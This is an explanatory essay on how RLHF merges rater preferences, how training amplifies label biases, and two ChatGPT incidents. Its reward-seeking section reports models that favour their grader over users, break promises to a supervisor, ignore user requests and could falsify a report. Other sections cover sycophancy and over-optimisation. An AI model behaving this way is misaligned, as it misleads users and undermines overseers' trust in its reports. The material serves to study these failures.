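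Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was. They proved that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the alternatives. Adding up the shares gives the same order:

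| Answer | Preferred to a | Preferred to b | Preferred to c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| b | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| c | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

The proof uses the fact that training raises an answer's score when the model predicts too few wins for it and lowers the score when it predicts too many. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, therefore equals its actual average win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

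In this example, the best fit puts b about 0.53 points above a and a about 0.99 above c. The reward model then predicts that 63% of raters would choose b over a, although only 45% do. This error arises because b's unanimous win over c raises b's score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models have to generalise, which can cause worse problems. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a reward model limited to a fixed set of features can score one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

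### Whether the compromise should win

There is a good case for answer b. Every rater ranks it first or second, while 45% rank answer a last. A developer who can give only one answer to millions of people may reasonably choose the one that nobody strongly objects to.

But *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example with favourite colours and calls the result counterintuitive, because a majority wanted something else. Halpern and colleagues mention an old criticism that Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones. An assistant trained this way might answer every request for advice with a list of considerations. The compromise is also a poor choice when a question has a correct answer. If 55% of raters did the craft-box arithmetic and 45% didn't, an answer acceptable to both groups may well avoid the numbers.

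Ideally, the developer would know how much each group cares, but comparisons don't record that. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on users' choices would leave out this information, even though the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

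If each rater makes only one comparison, the developer can't tell whether the raters don't care or are split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish these cases under certain conditions, provided the developer records which labels came from the same person.

Routine decisions about the data, such as when to merge the raters' labels, can also change the winner even if the raters' opinions stay the same. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, the labels become "a over b", "a over c" and "b over c", and a wins instead. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat.

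*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows the majority when a single rater labels each comparison. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is then one person. A reward model also learns from many similar pairs, so it probably still averages across raters.

The result also depends on c, although nobody ranks it first. If raters see only a and b, a wins. With all three in the data, b wins only if c makes up more than a tenth of the answers. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the data may determine which answer scores highest. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

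Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In every hundred raters, 55 favour a. If 36 of those 55 claimed to prefer c to b, b's total would fall to 1.09 and a would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who vote on a public site might.

### What raters disagree about

A 55–45 split would matter less if most real disagreements were mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets that kept each rater's judgement. Raters favoured different answers, and at least one had more than a slight preference, in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, including pairs that Nvidia had filtered out.

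The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes, often finding more than one. Length and level of detail were a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For a prompt about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, raters chose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Formatting was a factor in 20% of the MultiPref cases and 32% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

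Ambiguous requests accounted for another 20% and 22%. When a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, it introduced itself as a server in one answer and displayed a command prompt in the other, both sensible readings of the request. Errors in the answers were a factor in only 14% and 24% of cases, though raters may have missed some errors or disagreed about how serious they were.

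These percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers had to guess at raters' reasons. Some raters might also have chosen differently on another day. But the examples suggest that not all disagreement is label noise, since more training won't make a rater who wants a 53-word response prefer a 356-word one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models reflect these splits. Ideally, a model would give two answers similar scores when raters are divided. In the models they tested, the score gaps on divisive pairs were about as large as on pairs where raters agreed, even when the models were trained on every rater's label instead of the majority label. Given one pair of each kind, choosing the one with the smaller score gap identified the divisive pair only 40–49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

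### Conflicts between datasets

Developers often combine several preference datasets, which adds disagreements between groups of raters. Movva and colleagues compared the features that predicted people's choices in different datasets. Informal language and jokes helped an answer win on Reddit, where the data comes from reactions to comments, and on Arena, the public site for comparing models. The same features made an answer less likely to win in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 preference data.

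Refusals show a similar conflict. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, answering a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points.

Suppose informal answers win 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size. In the combined data they win 50%, so the best-fitting reward for informality is zero, which matches neither group. If the first dataset is three times as large, informal answers win 55% overall and the reward for informality becomes 0.2 points. The developer may have influenced the model's tone without meaning to, by choosing how much of each dataset to include.

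A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it might learn to reward jokes only when a request reads like a Reddit post. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets could cancel out preferences or have unexpected effects, but they didn't test this by training models on mixtures.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one mixture, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on both has no information about which quality raters were judging. They gave reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The model trained on both preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. But on ordinary requests, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer only 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

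### Keeping the disagreement

One alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that people are likely to disagree. Zhang and colleagues' versions picked out the divisive pair 58–65% of the time, and the best one predicted raters' choices as accurately as standard models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues made their reward model cautious by judging each answer on a score near the bottom of its range. Their best version cut the rate of preferring harmful replies from 25.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. But this approach gives a veto to whoever likes an answer least, which is sensible for dangerous requests but would make advice about leaving a job even blander than Borda count does. Developers can avoid this by using the cautious score only for safety and using the range elsewhere to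 find pairs that need a closer look, though at 58–65% they would still miss many of those pairs.

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each group of raters. For the job question, one model would score the clear recommendation higher and another the balanced answer, and the assistant could offer both. But groups based on nationality or age would hide a lot of disagreement, since the survey behind Community Alignment found that preferences varied widely within every country. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that doesn't sort raters into groups first. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed split. The developer still has to decide which model a given user gets.

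In the Community Alignment dataset, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs. No other feature they examined divided raters as much. A single reward model would favour bullet points for everyone, including the nearly one-fifth of users who prefer paragraphs, whereas personal rewards could reflect each user's preference.

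A model rewarded for pleasing each person could flatter those who like flattery and reinforce everyone's political views. Movva and colleagues therefore suggest personalising only low-risk features such as formatting. Personalising the use of paragraphs and lists, based on up to 16 conversations from each rater, improved a standard measure of how well they could predict that rater's other choices by at most 1.1%. This approach is safe, but it leaves most of what people disagree about unresolved.

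When individual taste shouldn't settle a disagreement, a developer can set a house policy, such as having the model ask for clarification whenever a request is ambiguous. Critics can fairly object that this replaces the raters' preferences with those of the company's staff. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution is also made by combining people's preferences, and that someone still has to use judgment when its principles conflict. But Borda count and majority voting also impose a policy, and outsiders can at least read and criticise a written policy.

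A house policy may also make a model look worse in automatic tests. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. In 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred a different answer in five of them. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. A developer with a house policy would then need a separate test to check whether its model follows that policy.

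## How training magnifies what the labels recorded

Some labels will be wrong however a developer merges the raters' judgements. The damage depends mainly on whether the errors point in the same direction. A model can still turn out well when one label in five is wrong, if the errors are random, but a slight, consistent preference for flattery in the labels can teach it to flatter users.

### Random errors and systematic ones

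Suppose raters prefer the more accurate answer with probability p, and each click has a probability ε of recording the opposite of what the rater meant. The share of labels that favour the accurate answer is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With p at 80% and ε at 20%, this comes to 68%. The accurate answer's lead in the reward model falls from ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points, to ln(68/32), or about 0.75. It still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below 50%. Extra data makes up for the noise, though ruling out an even split with the same confidence takes just under four times as many labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, by Shen, Sharma and Qin, treats scale, label noise and information content as separate properties of a preference dataset.

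Some randomness would remain even if nobody misclicked. Most public datasets have one label per pair, so a pair that splits raters 60–40 appears in the data as a plain win for one side. No developer can afford enough labels to estimate the true split for every pair in a dataset. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that for pairs between 30–70 and 70–30, an estimate to within 10 points would take 28 to 97 labels each, depending on how confident the developer wants to be.

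Lin and colleagues suggest dropping the close pairs instead. An initial reward model scores both responses in every pair, and the developer keeps the pairs with the largest gaps between scores. To check whether the gap is related to how consistently a pair is judged, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data twelve times each. GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times on more than half of the pairs in the top fifth by score gap, and on fewer than 40% in the bottom fifth. They report that reward models and policies trained on the filtered data did better, although Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering out uncertain labels generally hurt.

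The filter's weakness is that its scores come from a reward model trained on the same labels. If that model has learned to score long answers higher, pairs with a big difference in length will have large score gaps and stay in the dataset. This filtering removes noise but may concentrate a bias.

Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose raters see pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 55% of the time. With 100 labels, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the bias is easy to miss. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about 1 point, and the reward model can learn the bias quite precisely. Extra labels from the same raters only refine its estimate of their biased preferences.

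Random errors can also distort the result if raters find one quality harder to judge than another. Suppose raters prefer the more accurate answer 80% of the time when they can tell which it is, and the friendlier answer 70% of the time. They can always tell which answer is friendlier, but they misjudge which is more accurate in 30% of pairs. The labels then favour accuracy only 62% of the time, which is worth 0.5 points, while friendliness is still worth 0.8. A friendly wrong answer therefore scores higher than a curt correct one, even though the raters care more about accuracy and have no bias against it.

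### The policy that training aims for

A difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points in a reward model sounds harmless. What it does to the policy follows from the training objective, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the policy π should maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Now define a policy π* that multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β):

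π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*. DPO uses the same relationship. Lin and colleagues give its preference formula, in which β log(π*/π₀) replaces the reward, so the exponential remains even without a reward model.

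Z cancels when we compare two answers. If one scores Δ points more than the other, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(Δ/β). A feature that wins a share w of comparisons, other things equal, is worth ln(w/(1 − w)) points, so its odds grow by a factor of

(w / (1 − w))^(1/β).

A feature that wins 55% of comparisons is worth about 0.2 points of reward. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by e², or about 7.4. If one answer in ten had it before training, the odds go from 1:9 to about 0.83:1, so a five-point lean among the raters raises the share of answers with the feature by 35 points, to about 45%.

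The table gives the share of answers with a feature after training, if 10% had it at the start:

| Share of comparisons the feature wins | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 12% | 20% | 36% |
| 55% | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 20% | 86% | 99.7% |

RLHF works because of this same arithmetic. Labelers also prefer good qualities by modest margins, and training makes those qualities consistent. The arithmetic also explains why random noise does so little harm to a strong preference. At β = 0.1, the 80% preference that noise cut to 68% would still raise a feature from 10% of answers to 99.5%.

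These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, though real runs usually stop short of it. They also assume that the reward model fits the labels perfectly and adds up the value of each feature separately, and that answers with and without the feature are equally good in other respects on every prompt. In practice, a feature may be common on some prompts and almost absent on others, which changes the average. Developers also often rescale rewards, and since only the ratio r/β matters, a β of 0.1 in one project may be equivalent to 0.5 in another.

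Some of the calculation's simplifications make the effect look smaller than it can be. For example, it treats a feature as present or absent, but many features come in degrees. Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs with two or three headings, and it ended up writing 81 headings.

### Length, agreement and confidence

Researchers have focused mostly on three features that raters reward slightly too much. The best-known studies date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far less capable than today's best.

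Length was the easiest to measure. In 2023 Singhal, Goyal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. This casts doubt on the evaluations as well as the reward models, since a judge who likes long answers will rate a long-winded model as improved.

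The main early study of agreement with users is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues published the same year. They had a language model describe the answers in Anthropic's preference data, then tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive. People and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

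*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that language models seldom expressed uncertainty even when they were wrong, and that the raters behind several preference datasets had marked down answers that expressed it. The 14-point penalty that Movva and colleagues measured two years later for answers that hedged or deflected fits this finding. If hedged answers win 43% of comparisons and direct ones 57%, then on the assumptions above, with β at 0.1, a model that used to hedge in 30% of its answers would hedge in about 2.5% after training. Raters may have been right to dislike hedging on the questions they saw, but the model would also hedge much less on questions where nobody knows the answer.

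*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats these as cases of one problem, reliance on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't what the developer wanted. A reward model that relies on one still does well on new pairs from the same source, because the shortcut predicts those labels too. A developer who tests only on held-out labels from the same raters will therefore miss the problem.

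Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of eight public preference datasets. Its scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and sycophancy. Their remedy, which they call PRISM (it has no connection with the dataset of that name), starts by measuring the suspected shortcuts. A program counts characters, and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how far an answer agrees with or flatters the user. The training loss then changes in two ways:

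- The score gap that counts towards predicting a label shrinks by an amount that depends on how alike the two answers are on those features.
- A penalty grows with the square of the correlation between the scores and each feature, across a batch of answers.

The correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell to nearly zero. The new reward model scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a standard one built from the same Llama model and 87.0 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Policies trained with the new model also won more often on an automatic benchmark, and their answers were of moderate length.

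The lead was just as narrow on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style to test whether reward models rely on shortcuts. The new model averaged 71.0, against 70.1 for the next best. On the hard comparisons it was right only 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, so some feature of the wrong answers must still have raised their scores. One rival reached 53.0% on the same comparisons.

Zero correlation may also be the wrong target. An answer that works through the craft-box costs is longer and better than one that doesn't, so a reward model with no preference for length on such prompts would have unlearned a real link between length and quality. Ye and colleagues' list of features also includes GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, which most developers would want a reward model to reward. Developers also can't penalise shortcuts they haven't thought to measure.

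### When a higher score means a worse answer

The amplification formula describes features that many answers already have. Training can also produce answers that were so rare at the start that nobody labelled any. When it does, the model can get worse after first improving, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Imagine that the starting model writes three kinds of answer. Ordinary ones score 0 and are worth 0 to the user. Good ones, about 10% of the total, score 1 and are worth 1. One answer in 10,000 is persuasive but wrong. The reward model gives it 2, and its real worth is −1. The optimal policy depends on β as follows:

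| | Ordinary | Good | Persuasive but wrong | Average score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.06% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.25 | 14% | 82% | 4% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.01% | 4% | 96% | 1.96 | −0.91 |

The score rises with each row of the table. The worth rises with it until β is about 0.25, then falls sharply. The developer probably wouldn't have foreseen this by checking the starting model's answers, because a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no persuasive wrong answer.

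The KL penalty delays the collapse, but it applies to any departure from the starting model, good or bad. The penalty for writing only the wrong answers is β · ln(10,000). When β is 0.25, that is 2.3 points, more than the 2 points the wrong answers earn. When β is 0.1, the penalty is only 0.9 points, and the wrong answers have the highest score after it is subtracted.

A short formula explains the turning point. Let q be anything measurable about an answer, such as its real worth. As β falls and 1/β rises, the average of q under the optimal policy changes at the rate

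d E[q] / d(1/β) = Cov(q, r),

the covariance of q with the score among the answers the policy writes at that moment. Early on, the policy's answers are mostly ordinary or good, and the good ones score higher, so worth and score move together. Later nearly all the answers are good or persuasive. Among those, the worse ones score higher, and the covariance turns negative. A reward model that ranked the first policy's answers almost perfectly can therefore be a bad guide to the later ones, with no change in the reward model or the labels.

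In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when policies are trained against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then trained policies to score well on the proxies. The policies' proxy scores kept rising, while their scores from the stand-in rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more labels improved the scores from the stand-in.

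The stand-in supplied every label in that experiment, so the labels contained no human bias, and the decline came from imperfect learning and limited data. With real raters, the policy still departs from what the reward model learned correctly, but the reward model may also have correctly learned that raters prefer flattery. Stopping training early helps with the first problem but much less with the second, because a fault that raters commonly reward can spread from the start of training.

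Feedback on the policy's newest answers helps here only if raters notice that the persuasive ones are wrong.

### Learning to please the grader

A policy might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than favouring length or flattery. This behaviour, called reward-seeking, would fit the labels better than accuracy or any other intended trait, because it earns the reward even where the grader is wrong. If a tenth of the rewards in a project favour the wrong behaviour, a reward-seeking policy would still earn that tenth, which a policy that always does what the developer intended would miss.

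Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to help the user and one whose goal is a good grade behave alike whenever the grader rewards helping. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

Researchers wrote thousands of fake documents, including memos, style guides and news articles, and fine-tuned models on them. One set described a world where the automatic grader of OpenAI's coding tasks favours one way of building a list in Python and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behaved, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate. If each copy then writes code the way its supposed grader favours,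 its belief about the grader caused the difference.

The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with someone else's. In early trials, documents described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that the other parties shared them. A model that started using the grader's favourite style might therefore have done so because it inferred that users liked it too.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. It did less well on the one trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers blame that model's training, because the version they started from already leaned towards the grader. Even so, the method may overstate how far a model favours its grader, so changes over time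 are more informative than any single measurement.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They ran 36 separate fine-tunes on each checkpoint to cover three points of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints chose the grader over each of the other three more often. Choices between the other three changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

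Quotation marks and loops are matters of taste, so the researchers also tried honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can complete its coding task only by using it. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed this:

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
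|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed its behaviour. When it learned that the grader wanted honesty, it almost stopped breaking the promise, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave similar results.

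The results might instead arise because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or remember them more often because they reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues tested these and several other explanations and found that none accounted for the results. Choices that didn't involve the grader changed only slightly, which supports their conclusion, since a model that was merely better at absorbing documents should have shifted there too. But in some tests models rarely recalled the planted facts, and it would be hard to rule out completely that they remember some parties better than others.

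Some of the evidence does not depend on planting beliefs in a model. In one transcript, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the checkpoint disregarded the user's request. The researchers chose that example for its clarity, but across their tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy them in 39–42%.

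Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

The grader in these documents was an automatic one for code, and the o3 run wasn't an experiment on human labels, so the reasoning carries over to RLHF only in part. A reward model trained on people's choices is also a grader, and its mistakes also reward a policy for following the reward model instead of the user. But coding tasks contain more and clearer clues about how they will be marked, such as unit tests, than a chat about a business plan does. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

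Within those limits, the result complicates the case for better data. Correcting the labels removes the extra reward for following a mistaken grader, but it doesn't give honest helpfulness an advantage. With a perfect grader, an honestly helpful policy and one that follows the grader both get full marks, and training can't penalise a motive that never shows in the answers.

### Which traits spread during training

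Højmark and colleagues watched one trait grow in one training run. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers want these measurements to provide a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

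An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start extremely rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be, and plotting the required diversity against the initial rarity on logarithmic scales gives roughly a straight line.

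A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a narrow habit, such as padding essays, begins with odds of 1 to 10, and reward-seeking begins with odds of 1 to 10,000. A full training run on one kind of task multiplies the odds of any successful strategy by e¹², or about 160,000. If essays are the only task, both strategies grow by that factor, and the odds of padding stay a thousand times higher. If the same run is split equally among ten kinds of task, each with its own shortcut, padding gets only a tenth of the training. Its odds grow by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3, and reach about 1 to 3. Reward-seeking works on all ten kinds of task, so its odds still grow by a factor of 160,000 and reach about 16 to 1.

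The calculation assumes that reward-seeking learned on one task carries over completely to the others, which may not happen in real models. It leaves out honest helpfulness, which also works across tasks and starts out far more common. Where the rewards are accurate, training on varied tasks should strengthen honest helpfulness as much as reward-seeking.

Varying the prompts and answers is the standard way to keep a model from relying on shortcuts such as length. If the hypothesis is right, this variety reduces reliance on narrow shortcuts but can favour the broadest one, especially where many of the rewards are wrong.

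## Two failures in ChatGPT and the limits of user votes

Companies also learn from their users. ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those votes helped train the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. A year later, OpenAI explained that a reward had led its models to keep mentioning goblins.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, and for this update to GPT-4o it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user from earlier conversations) and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

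OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave to each reward, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, while users' votes put the flattering one 1.5 points ahead. If votes make up 30% of the total reward, the candid answer leads by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 points. At 40% the two answers tie, and at 50% the flattering one leads by 0.25. Training magnifies these gaps exponentially. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.25 points multiplies the odds of the leading answer by about twelve, so raising the share of votes from 30% to 50% would move that twelvefold boost from the candid answer to the flattering one.

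Testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. If the candid answer leads by 0.25 points and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.1, it stays ahead after any one change but falls behind after all three.

OpenAI was already learning from its users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the ordinary signals the company uses to shape a model's behaviour. ChatGPT also shows users two answers side by side and records which they prefer. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, it did so millions of times a day, and training on the results contributed a lot to GPT-4o's popularity. Some staff had warned that relying on these signals too heavily could make the model unsafe.

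The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly suggested opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential.

### What OpenAI's checks recorded

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A model that flattered the user could still get full marks on a mathematics problem by solving it correctly.

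The safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm, though they also covered some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Someone who wants praise for a bad business plan isn't malicious, so these tests would probably miss a model that praises the plan.

In the A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their votes, preferences and usage with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

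There is no reason to doubt those results. But training had rewarded the model for winning votes, so it would be expected to score well in a test that counted votes, whether it had become more useful or only more flattering. The daily return rate, a separate measure, was also favorable.

The only warning before launch came from people. Experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Times's account is more specific. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right,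 OpenAI had identified the problem before the launch.

The company released the update anyway, because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The Model Spec should have counted against the release. OpenAI had published a new version two weeks earlier, on 11 April. As Fortune pointed out, the Spec says the assistant is meant to help people, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". But nobody had turned that sentence into a test that could stop a launch. OpenAI had numbers for votes and return rates, while its only evidence that the model was breaking the Spec was the opinion of a few testers.

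The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and complaints that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

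Going back one version did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored model was one of them. The company kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for many of them. The cases alone also can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

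### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the second failure to an optional setting that let users choose a personality for ChatGPT. One of the choices was "Nerdy".

The first sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin". Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

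After GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise in goblin mentions, OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. An internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly. Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, which explained some of the concentration, but not why mentions kept increasing from one model to the next.

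To find that out, the investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task, so differences between tasks couldn't explain a difference in score. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets.

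That figure measures how widespread the bias was, not how strong it was, but training can amplify even a slight bias. OpenAI doesn't say whether the scores came from raters or from a model. Either way, the fault resembles the preference for long answers. Creature metaphors probably appeared more often in playful answers, so rewarding playfulness also rewarded the metaphors.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But it found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. For example, if they had risen from 1 in 100 answers to 1 in 10 with the instructions, they might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without them. The same network writes both kinds of answer, and nothing in the training penalised mentioning goblins outside the Nerdy personality.

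The habit could then continue even without the reward, because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on those examples learns to imitate them. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures.

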